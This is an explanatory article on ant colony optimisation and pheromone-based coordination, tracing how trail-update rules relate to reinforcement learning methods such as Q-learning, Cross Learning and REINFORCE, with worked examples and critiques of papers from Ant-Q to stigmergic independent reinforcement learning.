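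The algorithm's main appeal was that it could be applied to other problems with few changes. It came within 10% of the best possible schedule when scheduling jobs across machines, and it was usually close to the best known answer when assigning facilities to locations. By 2006, the leading versions usually added a local search, which improves each ant's finished solution with small swaps before the pheromone update. Some of the quality comes from these swaps, so the results are harder to interpret as evidence about pheromone trails. In 2026 ant colony optimisation is an established general-purpose method, but a specialised solver is still the better choice for an ordinary travelling salesman problem.

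### Ant-Q: a trail that looks ahead

Ant System already resembles reinforcement learning. It has a table of numbers that guide choices, and it raises the numbers that led to good results. Gambardella and Dorigo (1995), in *Ant-Q*, brought the two closer by giving the trail an update borrowed from Q-learning. For the edge from town *r* to town *s*, the new value is

$$AQ(r,s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,AQ(r,s) + \alpha\Big[\Delta AQ(r,s) + \gamma \max_{z} AQ(s,z)\Big]$$

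*AQ* is the pheromone, and *z* ranges over the towns the ant has not yet visited. This is the Q-learning update with its terms regrouped, so α is both the learning rate and the share of pheromone that evaporates.

The "max" term is the look-ahead. Before the tour is complete, it gives an edge some credit for leading to a town with a strongly marked outgoing edge. Gambardella and Dorigo used α = 0.1 and γ = 0.3. Suppose an edge has a value of 2.0 and the best outgoing edge from the next town has 5.0. While the ants are still walking, the reward term ΔAQ is zero, so the new value is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 5.0 = 1.95. If the best outgoing edge had only 1.0, the value would fall to 1.83. When all the ants have finished, the edges on the best tour of that round receive a reward inversely proportional to that tour's length.

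The match with Q-learning is not exact. Two ants in the same town may have different choices left because they visited different towns earlier, but they read and update the same table. The usual guarantee that Q-learning converges therefore does not directly apply, although Gambardella and Dorigo suspected that some of the theory could be extended.

Ant-Q did better than Ant System on the harder of their test problems, a 48-city problem in which the distance between two cities depends on the direction of travel. The shortest tour there is 14,422. Ant-Q averaged 14,690 over 15 trials of 600 rounds, and Ant System averaged 14,889 with up to 3,000 rounds. On a 43-city problem of the same kind, Ant-Q's best run found the shortest tour in 238 seconds, while a leading exact method had not finished after 32 hours. A newer exact method took 492 seconds, but it also proved that no shorter tour exists,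 which Ant-Q cannot do.

To test what information the pheromone trail held, they froze it every ten rounds and had the ants always take the best-looking edge, once using both pheromone and distance and once using pheromone alone. Distance helped early on, but after about 300 rounds the ants did slightly better without it. By then the pheromone map was a better guide than the distance rule its designers had started from, even though no single ant had stored that information.

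It would be natural to credit the look-ahead for this, but a later experiment suggests otherwise. When Dorigo and Gambardella built Ant Colony System, they replaced the look-ahead term with a small constant, the pheromone level that every edge had at the start. Each ant that crosses an edge then pulls its pheromone a tenth of the way back towards that level. They compared this with Ant-Q and two other versions on the same 48-city problem, averaging over 25 trials:

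| What happens when an ant crosses an edge | Average tour | Excess over the shortest tour |
|---|---|---|
| Pheromone moves towards the starting level (Ant Colony System) | 14,625 | 1.4% |
| Pheromone moves towards the look-ahead value (Ant-Q) | 14,766 | 2.4% |
| Pheromone moves towards zero | 15,196 | 5.4% |
| Nothing | 15,308 | 6.1% |

The constant did at least as well as the look-ahead, and on the other six test problems the two were practically tied. It also took less computation, so they dropped the look-ahead. The benefit apparently came from the loss of pheromone on crossing, which makes an edge a little less attractive to the ants that come next, so they spread out around the best tour instead of copying it. A trail-laying ant does the reverse, though crowding on *Lasius niger* trails has a similar effect. Removing the part of Ant-Q that came from reinforcement learning did little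 harm, at least on problems of this size.

### Maps that steer vehicles

In ant colony optimisation, the pheromone values sit on the edges of an abstract graph, and the "ants" do not move through physical space. A digital pheromone map assigns the values to physical locations. *Digital Pheromone Mechanisms for Coordination of Unmanned Vehicles* (Parunak, Brueckner and Sauter, 2002) describes a software environment of this kind and its application to the control of air combat. The paper stresses that the environment takes an active part in coordinating insect colonies; on a digital map, software has to perform that role.

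A digital pheromone map divides an area into cells and stores a number in each. An agent that finds something of interest deposits an amount in the cell where it is. At regular intervals, the software spreads part of each cell's amount to the neighbouring cells and removes a share of the amount in every cell. Agents read the cells around them and move towards the higher numbers.

Digital pheromone maps add spreading, which ant algorithms don't need because an ant in a town can read the pheromone on every edge that leaves it. A vehicle in open terrain may be many cells from the nearest deposit and, without spreading, would read only zeros around it. Suppose a scout deposits 64 units in one cell of a long row. At each update, every cell keeps half of its pheromone and passes a quarter to the neighbour on each side, and then half of the pheromone in every cell evaporates.

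| | Two cells left | One cell left | Scout's cell | One cell right | Two cells right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | 0 | 0 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| After update 1 | 0 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| After update 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

After two updates, a vehicle two cells away reads 1 in its own cell, 4 on one side and 0 on the other, so it can choose a direction without any information about who made the deposit or why. The total on the map levels off at 64 units if the scout renews its deposit before every update, and halves with each update once the scout stops.

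The designer has to choose the spreading rate as carefully as the fading rate. More spreading carries the signal further but flattens the peak, so vehicles find the right area but have trouble finding the right cell. The designer can also keep separate maps, such as one for targets that attract vehicles and one for threats that repel them, much as Pharaoh's ants mark unrewarding branches with a separate repellent.

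In *Distributed pheromone-based swarming control of unmanned air and ground vehicles for RSTA*, Sauter, Mathews and colleagues (2008) applied pheromone-based control to mixed groups of aircraft and ground vehicles for reconnaissance, surveillance and target acquisition (RSTA). The comparison with ants is looser here because any ant that crosses a trail can smell it, whereas a digital pheromone is available only to vehicles that can connect to the computer storing it. The vehicles do not have to address messages to one another, but each needs a link to the map, and somebody has to keep the map running. Where radio fails, the designer's choice of where to store the map may matter more than the evaporation rate.

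### A fixed rule and a changing map

All of these agents choose by a rule that a person wrote. In ant colony optimisation the rule is the probability formula with its exponents, and on a vehicle map it is some version of moving towards higher values. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Stigmergic Independent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, note that in the classical ant algorithm the colony raises the concentration of the right pheromone, while each agent's policy stays as the designer set it. They consider this effective where the designer can settle the agents' behaviour in advance, and it makes the whole system easier to predict. The colony can still improve a great deal, but only through changes to the pheromone map. Some of these trail updates are mathematically the same as a learning rule.

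If an opponent plants decoys and scouts report them as targets, the map fills with false peaks. Vehicles drive to one, find nothing and drive to the next. The false peaks fade once the scouts stop renewing them, but the next decoy attracts the vehicles as strongly as the first, because wasted trips don't change how a vehicle responds to a peak. Unless the vehicles can change their own policies, a person has to notice the problem and rewrite the rule.

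## How a trail can do the learning

Some researchers count changes to a pheromone map as learning, even when every agent's own rule stays fixed. They treat the group as one agent. Its memory is the trail, and its policy is the probability that the next member will go to each site.

Vellinger, Antonic and Tuci (2025), in *From Pheromones to Policies*, apply this idea to the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. They hope biologists will one day engineer these worms into living robots that coordinate by pheromone. In their model, one worm at a time chooses between patches of bacteria and releases pheromone at the patch it picks.

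### From pheromone to a learning rule

A worm goes to patch *i* with probability

$$P_i = \frac{\tau_i A_i}{\sum_j \tau_j A_j}$$

where τ is the pheromone at a patch and *A* is the patch's quality, meaning how strongly its bacteria attract a worm. This is Ant System's formula with both exponents set to 1 and quality in the place of short distance. After each choice, the pheromone changes:

$$\tau_i \leftarrow \rho\,\tau_i + Q \ \text{ at the chosen patch}, \qquad \tau_i \leftarrow \rho\,\tau_i \ \text{ at the others}$$

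Here ρ is the share of pheromone kept, although Vellinger and colleagues call it the evaporation rate. The deposit *Q* is the same at every patch, whereas an ant in Ant System deposits more for a shorter tour.

Suppose two patches have qualities 2 and 1, and each starts with 1 unit of pheromone. Each round they keep 90% of their pheromone, and a worm deposits 0.5.

| | Pheromone at patch 1 | Pheromone at patch 2 | Chance that the next worm picks patch 1 |
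|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 2 / 3 = 0.667 |
| After a worm picks patch 1 | 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.8 / 3.7 = 0.757 |
| After a worm picks patch 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 | 1.8 / 3.2 = 0.5625 |

The first worm picks patch 1, the better patch, two times in three. After its choice, the average chance of picking patch 1 rises slightly, to 0.692.

To get a learning rule, Vellinger and colleagues rewrite the update in terms of the probabilities alone. Let *S* be the sum in the denominator, which is 3 at the start. When a worm picks patch *k*, evaporation shrinks *S* to ρ*S* and the deposit adds *QA*ₖ. The new denominator is therefore ρ*S* + *QA*ₖ, and the deposit makes up the fraction

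$$r_k = \frac{Q A_k}{\rho S + Q A_k}$$

of it. The old pheromone makes up the rest, and evaporation has shrunk it equally at every patch, so it still divides the remaining 1 − *r*ₖ in the old proportions. The probabilities become

$$P_k \leftarrow P_k + r_k\,(1-P_k), \qquad P_i \leftarrow P_i - r_k\,P_i \ \text{ for every other patch } i$$

In the example, if the worm picks patch 1, *r* is 1 / 3.7 = 0.27, which raises that patch's probability by 0.27 × 0.333 to 0.757. If the worm picks patch 2, *r* is 0.5 / 3.2 = 0.156, which lowers patch 1's probability by 0.156 × 0.667.

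These two updates have the form of Cross Learning, one of the oldest reinforcement learning rules, named after the economist John G. Cross. In Cross Learning, an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards it doesn't know in advance. Each reward is a number between 0 and 1. After choosing option *k*, the agent moves the probability of *k* toward 1 by that fraction of the remaining distance and lowers every other probability by the same fraction. On average, options that give more reward than the agent's current average become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

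### Limits of the equivalence

The two rules are not quite mathematically equivalent, although Vellinger and colleagues say they are. In Cross Learning, *r* is just the reward for option *k*, but on the trail it also depends on the total stock of pheromone. With the numbers above, the stock grows from 2 units to 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Once nearly all of it is at patch 1, *S* is about 10, and another visit to patch 1 gives *r* = 1 / (9 + 1) = 0.10, compared with 0.27 at the start. The same food therefore moves the group less than half as far towards certainty.

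The step also depends on how good a patch is relative to the others. When the stock has levelled off, the formula becomes

$$r_k = \frac{(1-\rho)\,A_k}{\rho\,\bar{A} + (1-\rho)\,A_k}$$

where *Ā* is the average quality of the patches, weighted by their pheromone. If every patch becomes twice as good, nothing in this fraction changes. A Cross Learning agent would take steps twice as large.

A closer match comes from honeybees. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified model of bees choosing a nest site. A scout inspects a site, advertises it by dancing for longer if the site is better, and then switches to the first site it sees another bee advertise. No bee compares two sites. Soma and colleagues prove that the preferences of a very large swarm change exactly as a single learner's would on average under a rule they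 name Maynard-Cross Learning, which divides each reward by the group's current average reward. The trail follows nearly the same rule, with a learning rate of about 1 − ρ. The bees lay no trail, so the group's memory is the number of bees committed to each site.

A group can agree without having learned anything. If two patches are equally good, *r* is the same for both. A patch with a 60% chance then gains 0.4*r* six times in ten and loses 0.6*r* four times in ten, so the expected change is zero. The worms still end up at one patch, because each deposit shifts the odds for the next worm, but which one is a matter of chance. A patch that starts with 60% of the pheromone is chosen 60% of the time. Cross Learning has the same property.

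Chance can also favour a worse patch. In the example, the first three worms all pick patch 2 about 8% of the time, and the probability of picking patch 1, the better patch, then falls to 41%. The drift still favours patch 1, but the group may settle on patch 2 before the drift has much effect.

The reward in this model is also odd. A Cross Learning agent learns an option's reward by trying it, whereas a worm responds to the quality of each patch before it chooses and then leaves the same deposit wherever it goes. If the worms could smell pheromone but not bacteria, *A* would drop out of the choice rule, and the trail would contain no information about the food. The trail therefore amplifies a preference that every worm already has.

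### Learning something that no ant can measure

A trail can also hold information that none of the animals has. Kious, Mailler and Schapira (2020), in *Finding geodesics on graphs using reinforcement learning*, prove this for a model in which ants leave the nest one after another and wander until they reach food. Every edge starts with one unit of pheromone, which never evaporates. At each junction, an ant chooses an edge with probability proportional to its pheromone. On the way home, the ant retraces its route, leaving out any loops, and adds one unit to each edge it crosses. The ants do not measure distance at any point.

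The mechanism is easiest to see with two routes, a direct edge and a detour made of two edges. An ant halfway along the detour finds equal pheromone ahead and behind, so it turns back half the time. An ant on the direct edge always arrives. If the direct route has a share *x* of the pheromone, the chance that the next ant comes home by it is

$$\frac{x}{x + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-x)} = \frac{2x}{1+x}$$

which is always more than *x*, unless *x* is already 0 or 1. At equal pheromone the chance is two thirds, exactly as for the worms choosing between patches of quality 2 and 1. The direct route's share keeps rising towards 100%. The extra length of the detour does the work of a lower quality, because ants on it are more likely to give up.

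Kious and colleagues prove that the ants find the shortest path on every network that can be built by joining pieces end to end or side by side. They conjecture that the same holds on any finite network. However, even the five-edge network shaped like a diamond with a crossbar needed a separate, harder proof under a slightly different marking rule.

The result depends on seemingly minor details of the rule. If ants respond more than proportionally to pheromone, they can settle on the longer route for good. If they respond less than proportionally, every route keeps some of the traffic. Perna and von Thienen measured exponents close to 1 in real ants, meaning a nearly proportional response, which suits this theory. The result also depends on where the ants lay pheromone. *The trace-reinforced ants process does not find shortest paths* (2021) covers ants that mark every edge they crossed, including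 those they backed out of. These ants find the shortest path on some simple networks with a direct edge from nest to food, but fail on three other examples.

Proofs for larger problems are coming slowly. *The two-nest ants process on triangle-series-parallel graphs* (Mailler and Varin, 2026) extends the theory to two nests sharing one food source, but again only for networks of restricted shape.

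### After the food moves

All these results assume the world stays the same while the group learns. Vellinger and colleagues tested their model with both fixed and moving food.

For the fixed case, Vellinger and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment, in which 299 worms in 58 trials spread over four patches of different densities during two hours. The model's curves follow the data closely, but they chose the size of the pheromone deposit to fit these same data, so the match is not an independent test. The earlier experimenters had also fitted the worms' distribution with a formula that has no pheromone term, and its goodness of fit was above 0.95 out of 1. The data therefore provide little evidence that pheromone affected the worms' choices.

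The simulation of the moving case had three sites, only one of which was any good. After 100 rounds, that site's quality dropped to zero and another site became as good as the first had been. Each run lasted 500 rounds. The group ended at the new site in only 13 of 100 runs and stayed at the old one in the rest.

This lock-in resembles that of Argentine ants on a long branch, but the model's choice rule alone can't produce it here. A site of quality zero has a probability of zero however much pheromone it holds, so worms that followed the rule would all leave at once. The simulation used a Cross Learning agent with a replay buffer, a store of past choices and rewards that the agent keeps learning from. The buffer represented the trail, and its size represented how long pheromone lasts. Old rewards from the first site probably kept the agent returning to it. A Cross Learning agent is also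 slow to leave an empty site, because a reward of zero leaves its choice probabilities unchanged.

The trail model itself can get stuck on the old site if that site keeps some of its quality. If 50 worms in a row pick patch 1 in the worked example, patch 2 keeps only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005 units of pheromone, while patch 1 has almost 5. If the qualities then swap, patch 2 is twice as good as patch 1, but the next worm has only a 0.2% chance of picking it.

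A floor on the pheromone would change this considerably. Vellinger and colleagues require that the pheromone's pull never fall below 1, but they leave this requirement out of their algebra. With the floor, the chance after the swap would be 29%, and the group would soon move. The floor in the MAX–MIN Ant System works the same way.

### A minority that ignores the trail

As a remedy, Vellinger and colleagues propose making some worms unable to smell pheromone. These worms still release it but choose patches by the bacteria alone. When 10% of the worms were of this kind, the group moved to the new site in all 100 runs.

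The two-patch example shows why only a few worms need to ignore the trail. After the qualities swap, a worm that ignores the trail picks the better patch two times in three. If a tenth of the worms do this, the better patch gets about 7% of all deposits, even if every trail-follower stays at the other patch. Once it holds 7% of the pheromone, a follower picks it 12.5% of the time rather than 7%, because the patch is also twice as good. The followers' deposits raise its share further, until it levels off at an average of about 94% of the pheromone. The drawback is that a few worms always go to the worse patch.

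Vellinger and colleagues compare these worms to a reinforcement learner's random exploration. The worms have an advantage, though, because they can recognise the better patch without the trail. They also have to keep releasing pheromone, or the others would have no new trail to follow.

How much the minority matters depends on how long the trail lasts. Vellinger and colleagues varied the buffer's size, the time before the change and the share of worms that ignored pheromone. With a small buffer, the group adapted quickly regardless of the other settings. Adaptation slowed as the buffer grew to about 400 and stayed slow beyond that. With these larger buffers, an earlier change and a larger minority both helped, and even a 1% minority could make a difference. Each setting had only five runs, which is very few for an outcome this uncertain. If the true success rate were 13%, all five runs would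 fail about half the time.

Other models also suggest that a group needs some members who don't just follow the rest. Soma and colleagues point out that if every bee only copies others, a site that no bee currently supports can never regain support, even if it improves. Small swarms can lose the best site this way even when the sites don't change. In simulations with ten sites, swarms of 500 scouts closely matched the theory and chose the best site, while much smaller groups often agreed on a worse one. Real bees sometimes commit to a site without having seen a dance. In a model of honeybees feeding at changing sources, *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of foraging honeybee swarms* (2019) found that recruitment matters less when conditions change, because bees can scout for themselves.

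Crowding is another remedy, and it does not require a special minority. *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants* describes colonies of *Lasius niger* that switched to a better feeder after 10 minutes on average, although their trail pheromone lasts at least 40 to 60 minutes. In the accompanying simulation, crowding at the old feeder had pushed most ants to the better one while the branch to the old feeder still had more pheromone. An engineer could get a similar effect by making a busy site less attractive, without making the trail fade faster.

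### Ant algorithms as gradient ascent

Ant System also resembles a learning rule. Meuleau and Dorigo (2002), in *Ant Colony Optimization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, show that it comes close to stochastic gradient descent, a standard machine learning method.

Meuleau and Dorigo treat the pheromone map as a long list of adjustable numbers. Any setting of these numbers determines how likely the ants are to produce each tour, and therefore their average score, defined as the average of one divided by the tour length. The gradient is the direction in which to change the numbers so that this average rises fastest. Calculating it exactly would mean listing every possible tour, which would already solve the problem. But a single random tour, which is what an ant produces, gives an estimate that is correct on average. Following such noisy estimates step by step is called stochastic gradient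 ascent.

In their version, an ant picks the next town *y* with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of the pheromone on that edge. On the way back, at each town *x* on its tour of length *L*, it updates the edges it could have taken:

$$\Delta\tau(x,y) = \frac{\alpha}{L}\,\big(1-P(y)\big) \ \text{ if it went to } y, \qquad \Delta\tau(x,y) = -\frac{\alpha}{L}\,P(y) \ \text{ if it did not}$$

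where α is the learning rate and *P(y)* is the probability the ant gave to town *y* when it chose. Suppose there were two equally marked edges, and α is 10. After a tour of length 20, the chosen edge gains 0.25 and the other loses 0.25, so the next ant takes the chosen edge 62% of the time. After a tour of length 10, the changes are twice as large and the figure is 73%.

This is the Cross Learning update again, with α divided by the tour length as the reward, except that the ant changes the pheromone, which then determines the probabilities. Meuleau and Dorigo identify it as a case of REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it earns. The case for calling this learning is stronger than it was for the worms because the deposit depends on how the tour turned out.

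Ant System only approximates this rule. Its evaporation weakens every edge by the same proportion after any tour, good or bad. The gradient version weakens only the edges that an ant could have taken but didn't, and weakens them more after a better tour. It doesn't change edges that the ant had no option of taking, because the tour gives no information about them.

Meuleau and Dorigo also tried the gradient calculation with Ant System's usual choice rule, where probability is proportional to pheromone. The update then divides by the amount of pheromone, so one ant taking a nearly unmarked edge can cause a huge change in the pheromone map. The exponential rule avoids this, but its ants need more memory than Ant System's because each must remember the probabilities it used at every step or recompute them before the trail changes.

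Gradient ascent improves the average score from the map's current setting, and it can stop at a setting that is only better than its neighbours. Meuleau and Dorigo conjecture, but don't prove, that a modified version with limits on the pheromone would always reach such a local optimum. They also acknowledge that their algorithm doesn't really deal with exploration. So the link to gradient methods explains why ant algorithms tend to improve, but the ants can still stagnate on a mediocre tour.

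### Pheromone as an estimate of value

In all the models so far, a site or edge gets more pheromone when more animals use it, though the amounts can also depend on quality. Panait and Luke (2004), in *A Pheromone-Based Utility Model for Collaborative Foraging*, instead put simulated ants on a grid and use the pheromone in each cell as an estimate of the cell's value, meaning expected future reward, as in Q-learning. A cell close to the food has a high value for an ant looking for food, and traffic has no direct effect on the estimate.

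Their ants use two pheromones, one whose values rise towards the food and one whose values rise towards the nest. An ant searching for food climbs the food pheromone and updates the nest pheromone as it goes, and an ant carrying food does the reverse. The main update rule is

$$U(s) \leftarrow R(s) + \gamma \max_{s'} U(s')$$

where *U(s)* is the pheromone in the ant's cell, *R(s)* is the reward for being there, which is zero except at the goal, and *s′* ranges over the neighbouring cells. The factor γ, below 1, makes the value fall with distance.

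Suppose an ant leaves the nest along an unmarked corridor, the nest's value is fixed at 1, and γ is 0.9. The ant gives each cell γ times the value of the cell it just left, so the first three cells get 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. After one walk, it can follow rising values home from any cell it has crossed. An ordinary learner instead updates a cell from the cell it moves to next. On its first walk towards a goal, it would learn something only in the last cell before the goal, and each further walk would extend the trail by one cell. In *Collaborative Foraging using Beacons*, Hrolenok, Luke and colleagues (2010) estimate that learning a path of *n* steps takes the ant about *n* steps and the ordinary learner about *n*².

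The method works because an ant that can walk from one cell to the next can also walk back. An ant-like robot that went down a slope it could not climb would lay a trail home that it could not follow.

Panait and Luke showed in demonstrations that the ants find paths around obstacles, straighten a path that starts out crooked and visit up to five places in a fixed order, but they did not prove that the values become correct. Boumaza and Scherrer (2007), in *Convergence and Rate of Convergence of a Foraging Ant Model*, proved this for a closely related model. They recognised the update as value iteration, a standard method that calculates the value of every state by repeatedly applying a formula like the one above. A computer normally applies the formula to all states in turn, but here each ant applies it wherever it happens to be. The values still converge to the correct ones, whatever they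 start at, as long as the ants keep making some random moves so that every cell gets visited again and again.

In Boumaza and Scherrer's simulations, adding ants could speed up convergence more than proportionally, which they attribute to how slowly a small group covers the whole grid. Updating every cell at once would be faster, so they regard the delay as a drawback of having no central computer.

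When the food disappears, ants that keep using a value trail erase it, whereas further visits to the old site strengthen a worm's trail. An ant that arrives at the empty food cell recalculates the cell's value from its neighbours. If the cell had 1 and its neighbour 0.9, the cell drops to 0.81, the next ant lowers the neighbour to 0.73, and so on. This requires an update that can lower values. Hrolenok and colleagues use a version that can only raise them, so they need evaporation to remove old trails when the environment changes.

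But evaporation also causes a problem, because it lowers values with time as well as with distance. In one of Panait and Luke's simulations, food circled the nest and passed behind an obstacle. The ants bent their trail around the obstacle and kept the bend after the food had moved clear of the obstacle. Evaporation and spreading had lowered the values on the straight route so much that it seemed longer than the bent one. When the two routes' values came close enough for some ants to try the straight route, they found that its value was higher than the faded one, and all the ants quickly switched to it.

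## Three ways to add pheromone to a reinforcement learner

In the models described so far, the pheromone map changes, but every ant or worm responds to it by the same fixed rule. Since 2001, several researchers have kept the map and had the agents learn a policy as well. A learning agent has an update rule, a reward and a set of observations, and the designer must choose which of these the pheromone will change.

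The choice of method affects how much an experiment can prove. If pheromone enters through the reward, for example, agents with and without it are learning different objectives, and a difference in their scores may come from that.

These agents learn how to respond to pheromone but usually follow a fixed rule for what they deposit. Panait and Luke observed the same of pheromone learners in 2004, and knew of few attempts in which agents also learned what to deposit.

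### A bonus in the value update

Monekosso and Remagnino (2001), in *Phe-Q*, changed one term of the Q-learning update. After an agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, receives reward *r* and arrives in *s′*, it calculates

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{b}\big(Q(s',b) + \xi\,B(s',b)\big) - Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)\Big]$$

Without ξ*B* this is ordinary Q-learning. The belief factor *B* expresses the agent's confidence in pheromone that other agents deposited. It is higher for an action *b* that leads towards more pheromone. The weight ξ starts low and rises during training as more agents succeed at the task, because early trails come mostly from agents that are still wandering.

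Suppose an agent's estimate for "go left" is 2.0. It goes left, receives a reward of 1 and finds two exits with estimated values of 5.0 and 4.5. The second exit has more pheromone, so the belief factors are 0.2 and 0.9. If ξ is 1, the sums are 5.2 and 5.4, and the update uses the second exit. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5.4 = 5.86, and the estimate for "go left" rises to 2.39, compared with 2.35 without pheromone. The estimate rises more because of the second exit's pheromone, even though the agent may never have tried that exit.

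A bonus for marked cells can speed up learning because a lone Q-learner extends its knowledge of a path by only about one step per trip. With the bonus, an agent that has never reached the goal can already prefer the cells on the way there.

Ant-Q also combines pheromone with Q-learning, but its pheromone is the table of value estimates, which all the ants share. Each Phe-Q agent keeps its own estimates and uses the pheromone as additional information.

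*The analysis and performance evaluation of the pheromone-Q-learning algorithm* (2004) reports that cooperating Phe-Q agents did better than agents that learned without cooperating. The speed of learning depended on the number of agents and on the size, spread and evaporation rate of the pheromone deposits, and tuning these settings improved the results further. A fair comparison would therefore tune the other learners to a similar degree, for instance by adjusting their learning rate.

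Running Phe-Q with a map of random marks would also help. Any bonus makes an agent more willing to visit the places that have it, so some of the benefit may come from this extra exploration rather than from what the other agents found.

The update also has a weakness, because the bonus becomes part of the estimate. Suppose two neighbouring cells are so heavily marked that stepping from either one to the other always brings a bonus of 0.2. An agent that walks back and forth between them earns no reward, but its estimate *x* for doing so settles where *x* = 0.9(*x* + 0.2), which gives 1.8. If the goal is one step away and worth 1, the agent will prefer to walk back and forth. A designer can avoid this by leaving the pheromone out of the update and using it only when the agent picks an action, so that the estimates depend only on reward.

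Phe-Q stores pheromone in the cells of the agents' world, so in a simulation the simulator maintains it during and after training. The designer must choose the deposit, spreading and evaporation rates, and the schedule for ξ.

### A target and a reward

In stigmergic independent reinforcement learning (SIRL), Xu and colleagues use pheromone to give each agent a place to go and a reward for getting closer to it. They test the method on a formation task, in which agents on a grid of 28 by 28 blocks try to form the shape of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. There are as many agents as blocks in the digit. The agents start at random positions, and each block can hold only one. At each step an agent can move up, right, down or left, or stay still. The score is the percentage of agents that end up inside the shape.

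The team's reward is the change in this score, which gives an individual agent little information about whether its own move helped. Xu and colleagues use the pheromone map to divide the work. Any block with pheromone can attract agents, and agent *i* picks block *j* within its sensing range with probability

$$C_{ij} = \frac{D(d_{ij})\,\varepsilon_j}{\sum_{k} D(d_{ik})\,\varepsilon_k}$$

where ε is the pheromone in a block, *d* is the distance to it, and *D* is a function that shrinks as distance grows. This is the choice rule of Ant System with *D* in the place of the heuristic. If two blocks are equally far away and have 3 units and 1 unit of pheromone, the agent picks the first one 75% of the time.

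Distance matters far more than pheromone at the published settings, though. *D* is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, and adjacent blocks are 1 apart. A diagonal neighbour would need about 3,000 times as much pheromone as an adjacent block to be equally attractive. Unless the code measures distance in another unit, the agents practically always pick the nearest marked block, and the amount of pheromone only breaks ties.

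The agent then receives a reward for moving towards the block *j* that it picked:

$$r_i(t) = \rho_1 \max\big(d_{ij}(t-1) - d_{ij}(t),\; 0\big)$$

Here ρ₁ is a scaling factor. An agent that moves one block closer receives a reward of ρ₁, and one that moves away or stands still receives nothing. This deals with credit assignment, since each agent's reward depends on its own move. But because there is no penalty for moving away, an agent could in principle step back and forth and collect a reward on every second step. If the formula subtracted reward for moving away, the gains and losses would cancel. The training sessions end as soon as the team's score improves, which probably limits the problem.

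When an agent acts, it also changes the pheromone in its own block:

$$\varepsilon_j \leftarrow \varepsilon_j + a_1 \ \text{ inside the target shape}, \qquad \varepsilon_j \leftarrow b_1\,\varepsilon_j \ \text{ outside it}$$

Suppose a block has 8 units of pheromone, *a*₁ is 2 and *b*₁ is 0.5. An agent raises the amount to 10 if the block belongs to the digit and cuts it to 4 if it doesn't. New pheromone also spreads a little to neighboring blocks, so a filled part of the digit attracts agents to its edges. Some of these blocks lie outside the digit, but the agents that go there erase the false marks. Pheromone also decays at a fixed rate wherever an agent is standing, which makes occupied blocks less attractive.

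This deposit rule depends on the designer giving every agent a way to tell whether its own block is inside the target shape. The agents therefore have to learn how to fill the shape, but they don't have to discover the digit.

The agents' neural network receives seven numbers: four for whether there is a neighbour on each side, two for the position of the chosen block relative to the agent, and one for whether the agent is inside the shape. A second network rates the agent's situation. Each agent compares its rating with those of any agents in the eight surrounding blocks, and moves only if its own is the highest. So SIRL also uses direct messages, though only between neighbours.

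Xu and colleagues hoped this rating could account for later rewards, but performance got worse as they gave the future more weight. An agent's next situation depends on what its neighbours do, so its predictions were poor. They avoided this small example of non-stationarity by using a rating that covers only the next reward.

All the agents train together on the digit 4, starting from about 7,500 saved arrangements. Each agent computes a correction to its network, and a "virtual agent", which never moves, averages these corrections and sends the same updated network back to every agent. The agents are independent in that each learns from its own observations and reward, but they end up with a shared policy.

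The virtual agent can also hold the pheromone map, or the designer can split the map among several of the agents. Either way, the agents must exchange messages with whoever holds it, both during and after training.

### How much of the score comes from pheromone

Xu and colleagues tested the networks on the digit 4 and then, without retraining, on five other digits. The table shows the average percentage of agents inside the shape, with the number of agents in brackets. The last row, calculated from the size of each digit, gives the expected score for randomly placed agents.

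| Method | 1 (65) | 4 (119) | 2 (161) | 0 (179) | 6 (128) | 8 (163) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRL | 96.6 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 95.1 | 96.0 | 96.4 |
| SIRL, ratings switched off after training | – | – | – | 85.7 | 87.8 | 88.7 |
| Pheromone and learning, no ratings | 84.9 | 83.2 | 81.9 | – | – | – |
| Learning, no ratings or pheromone | 33.9 | 46.7 | 37.9 | – | – | – |
| Pheromone and hand-written movement rules | 99.7 | 98.3 | 94.5 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 86.9 |
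| Random positions | 8 | 15 | 21 | 23 | 16 | 21 |

Removing the pheromone lowered the learners' performance by 37 to 51 percentage points, but the pheromone may not account for the whole drop, because Xu and colleagues also changed the agents' inputs and rewards. Agents without pheromone received their own exact coordinates instead of the position of a chosen block. They earned a reward for entering the digit's shape, and after that for staying inside it while the team's score improved. An agent far from the digit could therefore wander for a long time without any reward, whereas an agent with pheromone earned something for each step towards its chosen block.

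The coordinates also explain some of the failure on new digits. A network that receives coordinates can learn where the 4 is on the grid, which does little to help it find a 1. If the network instead receives the direction of a marked block, it learns only to walk there without colliding with other agents. The map and the sensor supply the digit's shape, so the network can fill an 8 as easily as a 4.

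An experiment could isolate the effect of the trace by shuffling the pheromone values among the blocks while keeping the inputs and the reward. Agents would still earn reward for approaching targets, but the targets would no longer reflect what other agents had found. Another useful test would remove the pheromone map and reward agents for approaching the nearest empty block of the digit.

The agents in the row for hand-written rules use pheromone but do not learn, and they did slightly better than SIRL on the 1 and the 4. Learning helped on digits that contain a ring, where agents following the rules got stuck outside because others had already filled the edge. Even there, learned movement alone did about as well as the rules, with SIRL scoring 85.7% on the 0 when Xu and colleagues switched the ratings off, against 84.8% for the rules. Most of SIRL's advantage on those digits therefore depends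 on the learned ratings, which the agents exchange as messages.

Seeing the neighbours' inputs did not help by itself. Xu and colleagues also trained learners that used pheromone without ratings and could see the inputs of all the surrounding agents. These learners scored between 82% and 86%, almost the same as those that saw only their own inputs.

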